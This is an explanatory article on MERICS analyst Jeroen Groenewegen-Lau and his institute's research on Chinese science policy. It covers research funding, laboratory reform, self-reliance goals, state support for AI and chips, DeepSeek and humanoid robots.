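# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau and MERICS research on Chinese science and technology policy

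## Who is Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, and what does the MERICS technology program do?

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau is an analyst of Chinese science and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He led the institute's Science, Technology and Innovation program until early 2026. He studies how the Chinese state tries to steer research and industry, including which laboratories and projects it funds, what it expects in return, and how far scientists and companies comply. He writes mainly for Europeans who have to decide what to share with China, such as officials, university leaders and heads of corporate research.

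Before working on science policy, Groenewegen-Lau took a master's degree in the languages and cultures of China at Leiden University and wrote his doctoral dissertation about Chinese popular music, according to a biography published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The commission advises the US Congress and heard his testimony in June 2025. He spent more than ten years in China. In 2017 he set up the research portfolio on education, science and innovation at China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing, and ran it until December 2020. He was writing for MERICS by 2021.

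The June 2025 biography lists Groenewegen-Lau as head of program, but he is now Lead Analyst. His title changed between late February 2026, when MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page still listed him as head of program, and May 2, when its *Digital China* page listed him as Lead Analyst. Rebecca Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi now lead the program together. MERICS still listed these titles in early August 2026.

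### Who covers what

The program's output is easy to misattribute, because its members often write together and the institute publishes under one name. MERICS lists these fields for the people who matter most here:

- Groenewegen-Lau: strategic emerging industries (new sectors that Beijing singles out for support), research collaboration and technology transfer.
- Arcesati: technology, digital policy and artificial intelligence.
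- Hmaidi: the geopolitics of technology, semiconductors, data science and hacking.
- Wendy Chang: China's technology companies, its digital ecosystem and emerging technologies including AI.
- Alexander Brown: industrial policy and foreign economic policy.
- Altynay Junusova: space technology, quantum technology, critical minerals and dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses.

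The reports' bylines mostly match this division of work. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi wrote the institute's July 2025 report on self-reliance in AI, and Chang, Arcesati and Junusova wrote its April 2026 report on AI in robotics. Groenewegen-Lau's reports cover the innovation system as a whole, quantum technology (with Hmaidi), biotechnology (with Brown) and foreign companies that do research in China (with Jacob Gunter, who heads another MERICS program). He has also commented on AI, notably on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in April 2025, but there he focused on what the company's success implied about Chinese innovation policy.

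### The institute and its money

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013. According to the foundation's *Explaining China*, Germany had close economic and political ties with China but lacked research on the contemporary country. Stiftung Mercator remains the sole shareholder. It was also the only funder until 2018, after which the institute began to seek money elsewhere, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page. MERICS's tenth-anniversary text, *Getting China right*, describes the organization as Europe's largest research institute devoted to contemporary China.

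MERICS had a total budget of 3.96 million euros in 2024, according to its *Transparency* page. Stiftung Mercator supplied 52.6 percent of the funding and has promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. The German government decided in 2024 to add an institutional grant of 500,000 euros a year. France and Japan support the research under what MERICS calls a strategic partnership. Several German ministries, the European Commission and two British departments paid for projects or publications. Fifty-six member organizations, 32 public and 24 private, contributed about 240,000 euros in return for privileged access to the institute's expertise.

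More recent figures come from the register in which organizations that seek to inform or influence the German parliament must disclose their finances. For 2025, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists just over 2.14 million euros from Stiftung Mercator and up to 470,000 from the German Foreign Office. The research ministry gave between 160,000 and 170,000 euros for three projects, one each on corporate innovation in and with China, critical technologies, and how China uses civilian research for military purposes. Britain's Foreign Office gave slightly less for two projects, one of them confidential.

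The institute gets about half its income from a private foundation and much of the rest from European governments, which are also the audience for its advice. According to its *Governance* page, MERICS refuses money that would give funders a say over its findings, keeps sole editorial control and takes nothing from anti-democratic actors. These are its own assurances, and one member of its four-person advisory board heads the Asia and Pacific division of the German Foreign Office, a major funder. Readers therefore have reason to check who paid for each report, though none of this is evidence that a funder has shaped a conclusion.

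MERICS's rules give priority to European money but allow American money. *Controlling the Innovation Chain* (Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, 2023), a study of China's innovation system prepared for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), acknowledges support from the US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research on its opening page. The US government was restricting technology sales to China at the time. The study's advice is for European laboratories and companies, and it describes China as an attractive innovation partner that will likely remain one for some time. IGCC and MERICS later published a joint series of policy briefs, including *Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024), on whether China's political system gives it an edge in science.

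### The China Tech Observatory

Much of the program's recent work on particular technologies belongs to the China Tech Observatory, which MERICS launched on September 26, 2024 (MERICS, 2024). The German research ministry agreed to pay around 460,000 euros over three years, which would fund the project until autumn 2027. The observatory tracks AI, semiconductors, green technologies, digital connectivity, biotechnology and quantum technology. The results appear on a public website and in a newsletter.

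Hmaidi leads the project. Groenewegen-Lau took on biotechnology and quantum technology; Chang took on AI, semiconductors and green technologies; Arcesati took on the regulation of AI and communications technology; and Brown took on biotechnology and green technologies. The economist François Chimits was to help with data. The grant works out at roughly 150,000 euros a year, far too little to pay five analysts, so the Observatory is presumably only part of their work.

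Germany's constitution protects academic freedom, so the state cannot simply tell universities which Chinese partners to drop. Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the research minister at the time, presented the Observatory as a tool to help them judge the risks themselves, and called China "a competitor and systemic rival in science and research." The project also includes workshops that bring natural and social scientists together and an annual conference on data about China. MERICS explained that information from China had become harder to get and researchers needed to pool what they had.

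### The Chinese sanctions

Chinese sanctions have added to MERICS's difficulties. On March 22, 2021, Beijing sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS, in retaliation for sanctions the European Union had imposed that day on Chinese officials and one Chinese entity over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Announces Sanctions on Relevant EU Entities and Personnel* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused its targets of spreading "lies and disinformation," barred "the individuals concerned and their families" from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and associated companies and institutions from doing business with China.

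The announcement names MERICS but none of its employees, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers them. In practice, people read it as a ban on all staff. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) reported that the institute's more than 30 analysts could no longer visit China. MERICS rejected the allegations and said it would continue its fact-based analysis. Groenewegen-Lau's work for China Policy had ended three months earlier.

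The journalist Kinling Lo reported in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* that an unofficial Chinese delegation later met MERICS on a visit to Europe and is understood to have discussed rolling back the sanctions, but the visit coincided with an EU decision to extend its own. In April 2025 China lifted its sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament and its committees, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) noted the next day that the sanctions on MERICS remained.

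The ban can be flexible. *Minister Sjoerdsma leads China trade mission amid tensions* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a Dutch politician on the same 2021 list, traveled to Beijing and Shanghai in July 2026 as foreign trade minister and met China's commerce minister. But China may well admit a minister it needs to talk to without lifting its sanctions on a think tank. No one seems to have announced an end to the sanctions on MERICS, so it is safest to assume they still apply.

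### How the research works

The program relies first on close reading of Chinese policy documents, including plans, leaders' speeches, funding calls, and the criteria officials use to evaluate scientists. Training in Chinese is useful for this work. A change in an evaluation rule can matter more to a laboratory than a speech by Xi Jinping, but few Europeans will ever come across it. In a 2026 MERICS news briefing, *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang*, Groenewegen-Lau urged Europeans who still see technology cooperation with China as mainly commercial to "get hold of the papers Beijing's policymakers are reading."

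Policy documents record what the government intends, though, and plans can fail. In 2018 the government announced that it would have 700 state key laboratories (research laboratories with central recognition and steady funding, subject to periodic review) by 2020. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha could find 533. The second method is therefore to assemble lists of projects and institutions and see where the support went. For the 2023 study they used science ministry data on 5,262 national research projects launched between 2016 and 2021. They found robotics terms in 124 of the titles, about 2.4 percent, and 17 projects had gone to a single institute in the northeastern city of Shenyang. From there they could trace individual grants to a laboratory, a prototype or a company.

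These counts are approximate. According to a note in the study, its laboratory figures are the best available data but include laboratories since removed from the official lists. A title search also misses robotics work under another name. At least one figure must be a mistake. An overview chart puts the funding of a typical national key project at about 20 billion yuan, which would total 18 trillion yuan a year for some 900 projects. A grant of this type that the study describes in detail was worth 24 million yuan, so "billion" should probably read "million."

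In its research on companies, the program also uses surveys and interviews. These can reveal information that no Chinese ministry publishes, such as why a European manufacturer moved a development team to Shanghai. But firms choose whether to answer, and a firm with a large Chinese business has reasons to be careful about what it tells an institute that China has sanctioned.

All three methods work less well as China publishes less. In February 2024, MERICS published a full report on how hard it is to get information from the country, and Hmaidi wrote a year later that growing secrecy in science and technology made China's progress harder to decipher. When a ministry stops publishing a list of projects, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the program has shrunk or become sensitive, which would point to opposite conclusions. Visiting laboratories and talking to officials might fill some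 of the gaps, but MERICS staff mostly have to work from Berlin.

### The minimum on Chinese science policy

China's Five-Year Plans set the government's priorities for the economy and society. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Ministries and local governments then write more detailed plans for their own sectors and regions. For example, the robotics plan for the fourteenth period set targets of at least 20 percent annual revenue growth and three to five industrial clusters by 2025. Officials, banks and firms can see from such a plan where support is likely to go, but it does not order companies to take specific actions.

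Some of that support comes as research grants. In the system Groenewegen-Lau and Laha described in 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology had the central role. It ran the national key projects and, since 2018, had also overseen the foundation that funds basic research. Siasun, a robotics company in Shenyang, is an example of how a national priority reaches a firm. In 2017 it won 17 million yuan from the ministry to develop algorithms that predict human behavior, so that robots could work better alongside people. Local universities and public institutes took part, and the company reported 18 patents from the project.

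Another instrument is the government guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund meant to draw private money into sectors the government favors. The state puts in part of the capital, other investors add theirs, and the fund buys stakes in companies. This gives officials some influence over where investment goes without paying for all of it, but they risk backing the wrong firms.

Much of this aims at technological self-reliance, which means making critical technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut China off. Beijing had pursued versions of it for years, including in its science plan for 2006 to 2020 and in Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from 2015. In April 2018 the United States barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and within weeks the company had halted its main operations. Washington lifted the ban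 in July, but Chinese leaders had seen how much damage it could do. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha date a new urgency about self-reliance to this period, and argue that security increasingly displaced economic growth as the motive for reorganizing research.

Later restrictions also pushed China toward self-reliance. Arcesati's brief for the IGCC series, *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), describes American technology giants cutting back or halting AI research in China, and the British chip start-up Graphcore leaving because of US export controls. Arcesati writes that Chinese companies sometimes resisted the state's security demands, but the leadership became more committed to self-reliance. Another brief in the series, *China’s Endless Frontier* (2024), covers an education ministry program called "organized scientific research," which directs university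 research toward technologies that US restrictions could affect while trying to keep some room for free inquiry.

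## Can the Chinese state direct research toward self-reliance?

Groenewegen-Lau has given two answers to this question. *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, written with Michael Laha and published in February 2023, describes the state's increasing control over research. *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, from February 2024, is more doubtful and concludes that Beijing steers industry much better than it steers science.

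The innovation chain is the idea in Chinese policy that basic research, applied research, commercialization and mass production form one sequence that the state can align. China's leaders adopted it in a national innovation strategy in 2016. By then, decades of decentralization had produced so many research funds, public laboratories and development zones that the central government struggled to steer them. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha find that Beijing tried to regain control by cutting the number of funding programs, slowing the approval of new laboratories and zones, ranking them in clearer hierarchies, and demanding more work on strategic needs and more marketable results.

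### Projects, laboratories and zones

Before 2016 China had separate programs for basic research, high technology, industrial research and several other purposes. The government merged many of them into the National Key R&D Projects, which last three to five years and are typically worth about 20 million yuan (just under 3 million US dollars). Sixteen megaprojects rank above these, worth about 50 billion yuan each, in fields such as aircraft engines and AI. The Natural Science Foundation awards about 20,000 much smaller grants a year.

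The merger removed the strict division between funding for basic research and for practical applications. Universities and research laboratories still win most of the key projects, but the government now expects products from them. In some funding calls, officials and companies set a problem and researchers compete to solve it. This gives the state more influence over what scientists work on, though it has hardly narrowed the range of topics. The 5,262 key projects in the study's data fall into 96 categories, from quantum control and stem cells to cleaner coal.

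The laboratories also form a pyramid. The top tier consists of 20 national laboratories and research centers, which do large interdisciplinary work. The 533 state key laboratories are below them, and most stick to one discipline. Beijing approved many of these between 2006 and 2014 and far fewer afterwards. It then began to re-select them for a new class of "national key laboratories." To qualify, a laboratory had to show that its work served national needs, solved problems in key technologies and had international standing. Those that didn't qualify would lose central support. Some laboratory heads immediately held conferences to explain how their work would fit. The process was due to run until 2025.

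The government also placed more state key laboratories inside companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and expected these laboratories to work closer to the market. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha overstate how far this had gone. They write in a chart title that the "majority of state key labs in China are enterprise based," but by their own count companies host 184 of the 533, or about 35 percent. The chart only covers laboratories established from 2006 to 2021, and the first company laboratories date from around the start of that period, so the title may be true of the newer laboratories.

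High-tech zones are districts that try to attract innovative firms and help them with incubators and technology transfer. The 173 zones produced 13.4 percent of China's GDP in 2021 and hosted 84 percent of the state key laboratories. In 2020 the central government told them to help "conquer" key technologies. It approved only five new zones after January 2018 and encouraged weak zones to merge with strong ones. Consolidation has been uneven because local interests in the zones are strong and Beijing, which announced reforms of funding and laboratories, never announced one for the zones.

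The science ministry had wanted 240 zones by 2020. The government also missed its 2020 targets for company laboratories (270) and for state key laboratories overall. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha attribute the slower approvals mainly to a shift from quantity to quality. This is plausible, but officials set all three targets in 2017 and 2018, after the 2016 strategy had made quality the priority. In November 2022 the ministry again planned for growth, to 220 zones by 2025. Parts of the government seem to have wanted different things, so the missed targets are weak evidence of central control.

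### What the data can show

The science ministry numbered the projects in each line consecutively, so Groenewegen-Lau and Laha could spot missing entries and search for them by hand. The missing entries appeared to be canceled projects. The two researchers also took a list of 469 laboratories compiled by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and added the year of approval for all but two. Their zone data came from an official 2018 catalogue, which they updated with later approvals.

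The count is careful and probably as good as an outsider could make. Its main gap is funding, because the ministry stopped publishing the value of individual projects in 2018, the year to which the paper dates the new urgency about self-reliance. The data therefore cannot show whether Beijing then moved funding toward the technologies it feared losing. For that part of the argument, the paper relies on policy documents and on changes in how officials evaluate research.

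Their running example is the robotics cluster in Shenyang. The Shenyang Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main national research organization. It houses the State Key Laboratory of Robotics, which has 82 permanent researchers. In 2018 the laboratory's work on police drones received a key project grant. The researchers published papers and demonstrated a prototype to representatives of the Ministry of Public Security and the Academy of Military Sciences.

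Siasun is a spin-off from the same institute. Its founder, Qu Daokui, sits on the laboratory's academic committee and has often talked about ending China's dependence on imported robots. Both organizations are headquartered in Shenyang's Hunnan District, where the local government plans a science city for around 100 research institutions and projects. The grants, laboratory, company and land are close together, as the innovation chain requires.

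But this is not an example of one invention going from grant to market. The drone project got as far as a prototype, and Siasun's patents came from a separate grant to Siasun. The subject of that grant is uncertain, because the Chinese project title in the study's endnote translates roughly as a performance tester for industrial robots, with no mention of predicting human behavior. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha also give no sales figures for anything that came out of either project.

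The laboratory's reviews are better evidence that the state can change what researchers do. In 2012 reviewers rated it "good" and advised it to publish more in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a database of leading journals. In 2017 it reported 149 papers, 64 of them in such journals, and was rated "excellent." In 2020 the government began to abandon the index as a measure because publishing more papers did not necessarily mean doing good research.

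The Shenyang organizations are still part of the system. In January 2026 China's industry ministry (MIIT) published its *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026), which names 67 results of key projects that the ministry wants to turn into products within two years. The Shenyang Institute of Automation is responsible for two of them, including a series of deep-sea sensors, and a Siasun company in Tianjin is responsible for one. Ten years after the key projects began, the ministry evidently thinks their results still need help reaching the market.

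### Why industry is easier to steer than science

The 2024 brief offers an explanation in its account of the new-style whole-of-nation system, the official name for mobilizing state bodies, laboratories and private firms to break technological bottlenecks. The system is modeled on the Mao-era program, run by a special party commission, that gave China nuclear weapons and missiles after the split with the Soviet Union. In March 2023, a month after the first report came out, Xi set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee the new system and turned the science ministry into the commission's supporting agency. According to Laha's *China's Endless Frontier*, the ministry lost most of its administrative functions.

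The commission has more power than the ministries but does not control everything. Laha points out that the education ministry has the largest budget of any Chinese ministry and directly oversees 65 universities that do scientific and technical research. Universities and colleges spend about half of the country's basic research money. Creating a commission in Beijing also does not fix badly organized research. Lei Chaozi, the education ministry's director for science and technology, complained in 2023 that many research teams did not really work as teams and that laboratories and centers had multiplied unchecked.

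Groenewegen-Lau compares the whole-of-nation system to China's Olympic program. Athletes train locally, compete at several levels and advance if they look able to beat foreign competitors. The state sets the goal and pays for much of the training, but leaves daily organization and refereeing to trusted partners. In industry, firms are the athletes, and local governments and industrial zones run many of the gyms.

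Exports help Beijing identify successful companies, as medals do with athletes. Beijing does not fully trust what local officials report about their companies, but foreign customers have no reason to flatter a Chinese firm, so companies that sell well abroad look more deserving of support. Officials can also judge domestic companies by how much market share they take from foreign firms in China, such as Apple and Tesla.

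This helps explain why the method works less well for science. Export figures are available quickly and are hard to fake, but a laboratory studying a new material may have nothing to sell for 15 years. Officials then have to judge it by papers, patents or expert opinion, which carry the risks that the Shenyang reviews illustrate. Exports are an imperfect measure even for industry, because subsidies or weak demand at home can also lead a company to sell abroad.

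The underlying difficulty is the gap between academic research and industry, known in Chinese as the two-layers problem. Groenewegen-Lau describes inventing something new as going from zero to one, and scaling it up as going from one to 100. China does well close to zero, where its scientists produce a growing share of the world's most-cited papers, and close to 100, where its factories make proven products cheaply and in huge volumes. It struggles around one, where someone has to turn an invention into a first working product and slowly bring it to scale.

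Neither side has much reason to cross the gap. Chinese firms tend to avoid risky basic research and regard it as the state's job, especially in strategic fields. Researchers have long built careers on publications. As evidence, Groenewegen-Lau notes that growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, has lagged behind growth in papers and patents. This is suggestive, but many other things affect productivity. His list of successes may be better evidence. In solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and smartphones, Chinese entrepreneurs built on ideas and components pioneered abroad.

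Beijing has tried many remedies, including open competitions to solve industrial problems, alliances between companies and universities, new research institutes closer to the market, and more patent rights for inventors. Groenewegen-Lau calls the effort piecemeal and slow, because the state wants researchers to be more entrepreneurial while it also centralizes control. He argues that by early 2024 Chinese policymakers had made a modernized industrial base their main framework for self-reliance. That means upgrading all of manufacturing, including steel and shipbuilding, and keeping it in China. This approach uses the country's strengths and makes breaking with China expensive for other governments, even where the technology is ordinary.

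The brief qualifies the 2023 report without contradicting it. Beijing gained more say over which laboratories keep their status, how reviewers judge them and what grant applicants have to promise. But the earlier report's forecast that central control would gradually reach "all segments of the innovation chain" now looks too strong, because being able to reorganize laboratories does not mean a government can make them produce what industry needs.

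Groenewegen-Lau expects the whole-of-nation approach to work best where China can copy an established technology, such as navigation satellites, high-speed rail, and perhaps chipmaking equipment. But having a technology to copy may not be enough. In *The Power of Innovation* (2026), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington gives the example of ballpoint pens. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country had to import the tips. The government gave producers more than 20 million dollars, and two years later a state-owned steel company announced that it had mastered the process. Yet imports were still growing in 2023. Kennedy also counts airliners among China's failures so far, whereas Groenewegen-Lau cites the C919 airliner as a success of an earlier megaproject. Since the aircraft exists, they probably disagree about whether building it is enough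 to count as success.

### Has Beijing named its priorities?

Groenewegen-Lau wrote in 2024 that public information did not support the idea that the state had a short list of technologies on which to concentrate its resources. The government had announced 15 new megaprojects for 2016 to 2020 and added AI in 2017, but it never published the science plan for 2021 to 2035 that should have contained the details. He also found no list of the people or institutions in charge of each technology.

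The closest substitute was a list of 35 "stranglehold" technologies, including lithography machines and aircraft engines, from a state-affiliated newspaper. The brief's main text dates the list to 2016, but its endnote gives 2018, the usual date and almost certainly the right one. The difference matters because the American ban on sales to ZTE came in April 2018. A 2016 list would seem to prove that Beijing had identified its weak points before Washington exploited them. Groenewegen-Lau has better evidence that the ambition predated the ban. In a speech in April 2016, Xi called for self-reliance in key digital technologies.

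Barry Naughton, Siwen Xiao and Yaosheng Xu came closer to finding a set of priorities. Groenewegen-Lau says they pieced together about 50 target technologies from scattered sources, some of them bottlenecks and others areas where China could gain an advantage. He calls this "a remarkable job" but says 50 technologies, many of them very broad, are too many to count as concentration. He adds that data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear priorities either.

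The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In *Re-engineering the Innovation Chain*, Naughton (2024) reports that total investment in China grew by just under 17 percent between 2019 and 2023, while investment grew by 115 percent in electrical equipment and materials and by 79 percent in computer and communications equipment. The figures include private money, but they suggest that capital moved into sectors the government favors. Naughton sees much less order within those sectors. He describes innovation consortia, in which a lead organization and its partners sign contracts to reach an engineering target. One for semiconductor materials has 21 members, including nine state-owned companies and only two private ones. There are probably hundreds of consortia, but no official list exists. Naughton calls the whole program "weakly planned, scattershot, and incremental."

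Beijing has become more explicit since then. On October 28, 2025, after a meeting of its Central Committee, the Communist Party released its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency* (2025) picked out the phrase in its title, which the party applied to six fields: semiconductors, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The legislature passed the plan itself on March 12, 2026, and it keeps all six. In the English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a separate box adds eight frontier fields:

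- AI
- quantum technology
- nuclear fusion
- life sciences and biotechnology
- brain science
- major diseases and new drugs
- deep-sea, deep-earth and polar exploration
- deep space

The 2024 claim needs updating because Beijing has now said publicly which fields matter most for replacing foreign technology. But these fields are whole sectors; advanced materials alone include specialty steels, ceramics, high-purity quartz and high-performance fibers. Another box in the plan lists ten new industries. Groenewegen-Lau's objection to the list of 50 applies here too. In the plan, the government also promises a national list of critical and emerging technologies, which could be a real shortlist, but does not commit to publishing it.

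China has fallen short of earlier goals for replacing foreign materials, industrial software and machine tools, according to the US-China Business Council's *China's Industrial Policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. In *Beijing Calls for "Extraordinary Measures" to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency*, Goodrich (2025) suspects that this new language reflects Xi's impatience with the results so far. He compares it to China's campaign against poverty, in which officials under pressure to meet targets allegedly tampered with the figures, and doubts that scientists would do better work under the same pressure. MERICS (2026) expects fiscal pressure to hold back the five-year plan's implementation.

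### What happened to the laboratory reform?

The re-selection of laboratories went ahead, and its results are easiest to see in Hong Kong. The city's government started restructuring its state key laboratories in late 2023, and the science ministry approved 15 in January 2025, according to HKUST, one of the universities involved. The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils 15 state key labs to drive global tech leadership* reported that twelve were reorganized existing laboratories and three were new. The overhaul closed underperforming laboratories, and two of the new ones work on quantum science, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Refocuses Hong Kong Labs on Quantum and National Priorities* (2025).

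It is much harder to tell what happened in the rest of the country. There seems to be no public total for the new national key laboratories, so outsiders cannot say how many of the 533 kept their status. They also cannot tell whether the laboratories that lost it had done poor research, in which case the reform raised quality, or good research of little strategic use, in which case it mainly narrowed the range of Chinese science.

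The reform was also unfinished when the new plan came out. The plan uses the new name for the laboratories and says that a "mission-driven, task-oriented" national system "will take shape." It also promises scientists more freedom to choose their methods and spend their budgets, more money for projects on which experts disagree, and a bigger role for companies in deciding what the state funds. These measures fit Groenewegen-Lau's diagnosis of the two-layers problem fairly well, but they are in tension with the demand that laboratories serve missions set from above. In July 2026 Hubei Daily (2026) printed a speech given on behalf of the party leadership at a national science conference that listed weak original innovation in some fields and inefficient research spending among the problems China still had to solve.

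## What do AI and biotechnology show about state-led innovation?

Two recent Chinese successes are hard to reconcile with these complaints. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known start-up in Hangzhou, released a language model that performed about as well as far more expensive American ones. In 2024 Western drug companies signed deals worth a record amount for medicines discovered in China. Groenewegen-Lau has written about both cases, and in each he argues that companies did well while it was becoming harder to finance a new technology firm in China.

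### The argument about DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model* (April 2025), Groenewegen-Lau bases his argument about AI mostly on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in exchange for a stake. According to the investment website Crunchbase, China attracted $33 billion in 2024, 32 percent less than the year before. Europe attracted $51 billion and the United States $178 billion. Four years earlier, China's market had been one and a half times the size of Europe's.

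He also counts unicorns, start-ups valued at 1 billion dollars or more. By 2024 China was producing about two new ones a month, 40 percent of the American rate but twice the European rate. China did this with less venture capital than Europe, so the amount invested is evidently a poor guide to how many unicorns result.

In his account, foreign investors matter because they brought advice on how to grow as well as money. They expected to sell their stakes when a company listed in New York, and they have less reason to invest if they cannot sell. Around 2020, Beijing began to insist that strategic technology companies be Chinese-owned, which effectively ended the US listing of the ride-hailing firm Didi.

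The state has tried to fill the gap. Companies owned by the central government put 40 percent of their investments into emerging technologies in 2024, five percentage points more than in 2023, and in 2025 Beijing pledged 1 trillion yuan for a new venture fund. His colleagues later reported that the money covers 20 years. That is about 50 billion yuan (7 billion dollars) a year, roughly a fifth of the venture capital China attracted in a bad year.

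Groenewegen-Lau's deeper objection is that officials choose companies for political reasons. In testimony two months later, he specified that state funds often seek local jobs and tax revenue, and that they tolerate failure less than private investors do. This is a serious handicap in venture capital, where a few big winners have to pay for many losses.

DeepSeek is his main example of the alternative. Most of its money came from a hedge fund set up by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Groenewegen-Lau writes that five other admired start-ups from Hangzhou had benefited from Chinese innovation policy, but that none of the six grew out of state procurement or government guidance funds. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can become a leader in its field without the state as its main investor. It is weaker support for the rest of the argument, because DeepSeek did not depend on venture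 capital either, and few founders have a hedge fund to draw on.

### Did Washington ban American investors?

A US Treasury rule that took effect on January 2, 2025, covers American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. It prohibits only some transactions and requires investors to report others afterwards, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Much Ado About Outbound*. For AI, how the rule applies depends on what a system is for and on technical thresholds, according to the National Law Review. The comment therefore overstates the rule when it describes a 2025 ban that keeps American venture capitalists out of these fields.

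The rule also came too late to explain most of the decline. American venture investment in China had already fallen from 14.4 billion dollars in 2018 to 1.3 billion in 2022, according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (July 2025). In that paper, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi describe the rule more accurately, as letting the Treasury scrutinize "and in some cases bar" investments. Investors may have anticipated the restrictions, but Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and the weak Chinese economy probably contributed more to the decline.

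### Will there be fewer unicorns?

Groenewegen-Lau predicted that the "number of tech unicorns will continue to decline." He presumably meant that fewer new unicorns would appear each year, although the literal wording refers to the total, which rises by about two a month unless older unicorns fail or lose value. Testing his prediction requires counts of new unicorns for 2025 and 2026 made in the same way as the 2024 figure. Good AI models and a few successful stock market listings can't substitute for those counts.

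The forecast is therefore open, and even a clear count of unicorns would not settle the underlying dispute. If state funds poured money into a fashionable sector and pushed up the price of its start-ups, the number of unicorns would rise, even though he criticizes this kind of investment. Something similar may be happening in robotics. The notes to CSIS's podcast interview with Chang, *Embodied AI and the Transformation of China's Robotics Industry*, mention politics driving "huge amounts of capital" toward the sector's companies.

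Chinese developers made seven of the 28 best language models on one index in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Chinese AI has not fallen far behind, even if the phrase "weakening innovation model" suggested it would. But we can't tell from the quality of these models whether officials or private investors should fund the next start-up.

### Where the state's money goes in AI

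Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi divide AI into layers and find that the state treats them very differently. It spends most on chips, for which a national fund known as the Big Fund has raised or announced 683 billion yuan in three rounds since 2014. Baidu and Huawei lead the work on the software frameworks that developers use to build models. The models themselves get much less direct help, mainly vouchers that cover 20 to 50 percent of a start-up's computing costs. Even in Shenzhen, the most generous city, these vouchers total at most 500 million yuan a year.

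In mid-2025 China's AI industry was weakest in chips, where the state spent most. Nvidia, the American market leader, sold more than a million of its H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips at lower prices. DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip not good enough to train its models. Chinese language models, by contrast, were catching up with American ones, helped by private money, open-source research from abroad and a home market closed to foreign rivals.

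An industry's difficulties could easily be the reason for state support rather than the result of it. Beijing concentrates on chips because factories are very expensive and Washington can cut off the supply. Testing whether subsidies do harm would require a chip industry under the same export controls but without the subsidies, and none exists. The report has better evidence of waste in computing infrastructure, where companies and local governments built so eagerly that up to 80 percent of new capacity went unused. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi judge the state's role in Hangzhou more favourably than Groenewegen-Lau does, crediting the city government with fostering start-ups through financial support and other incentives.

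One of their observations now looks mistaken. They thought DeepSeek's arrival had in a way ended the race among Chinese firms to build large models, and gave Kimi as an example of a developer exploring narrower uses. But in July 2025, the month the report came out, Kimi's maker, Moonshot, released Kimi K2, a very large general-purpose model that anyone can download.

Their account of Beijing's priorities has proved more accurate. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful as the H20. Beijing let a few important AI developers buy it but limited imports, as Chang reported in MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* (March 2026). The government was willing to slow China's AI companies somewhat to keep a market for domestic chips.

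In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, two weeks before the legislature adopted the new Five-Year Plan, Arcesati expected AI to feature throughout it and chips to receive massive support. A government program called AI Plus already aimed for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. She reads these targets as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. She would judge the results more by output per worker in each industry than by how many robots a factory has installed.

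The Caixin commentary calls the final plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued," while the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* stresses the plan's focus on spreading AI through the economy. Both readings can be right if Beijing cares more about using AI widely than about having the most powerful model. The plan's "extraordinary measures" cover semiconductors but not AI itself, which fits the division of support that Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi described.

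### Humanoid robots

Groenewegen-Lau ended his comment by predicting more dancing robots on Chinese television and little else for start-ups. A year later, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova examined robots in MERICS's *Embodied AI* (April 2026). "Embodied AI" means AI that acts in the physical world through a machine. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. It makes about 556,000 industrial robots a year, most of them fixed machines that do one job.

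The three analysts are skeptical of videos of robots dancing or kickboxing, because the robots are usually following a program or a human operator. In factories, robots carry loads, sort parts and do simple inspections, and the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, calls them "only half as efficient as humans." Most of the major Chinese firms use Nvidia's chips or software, and German and Japanese companies supply 90 percent of the special screws needed for precise movement.

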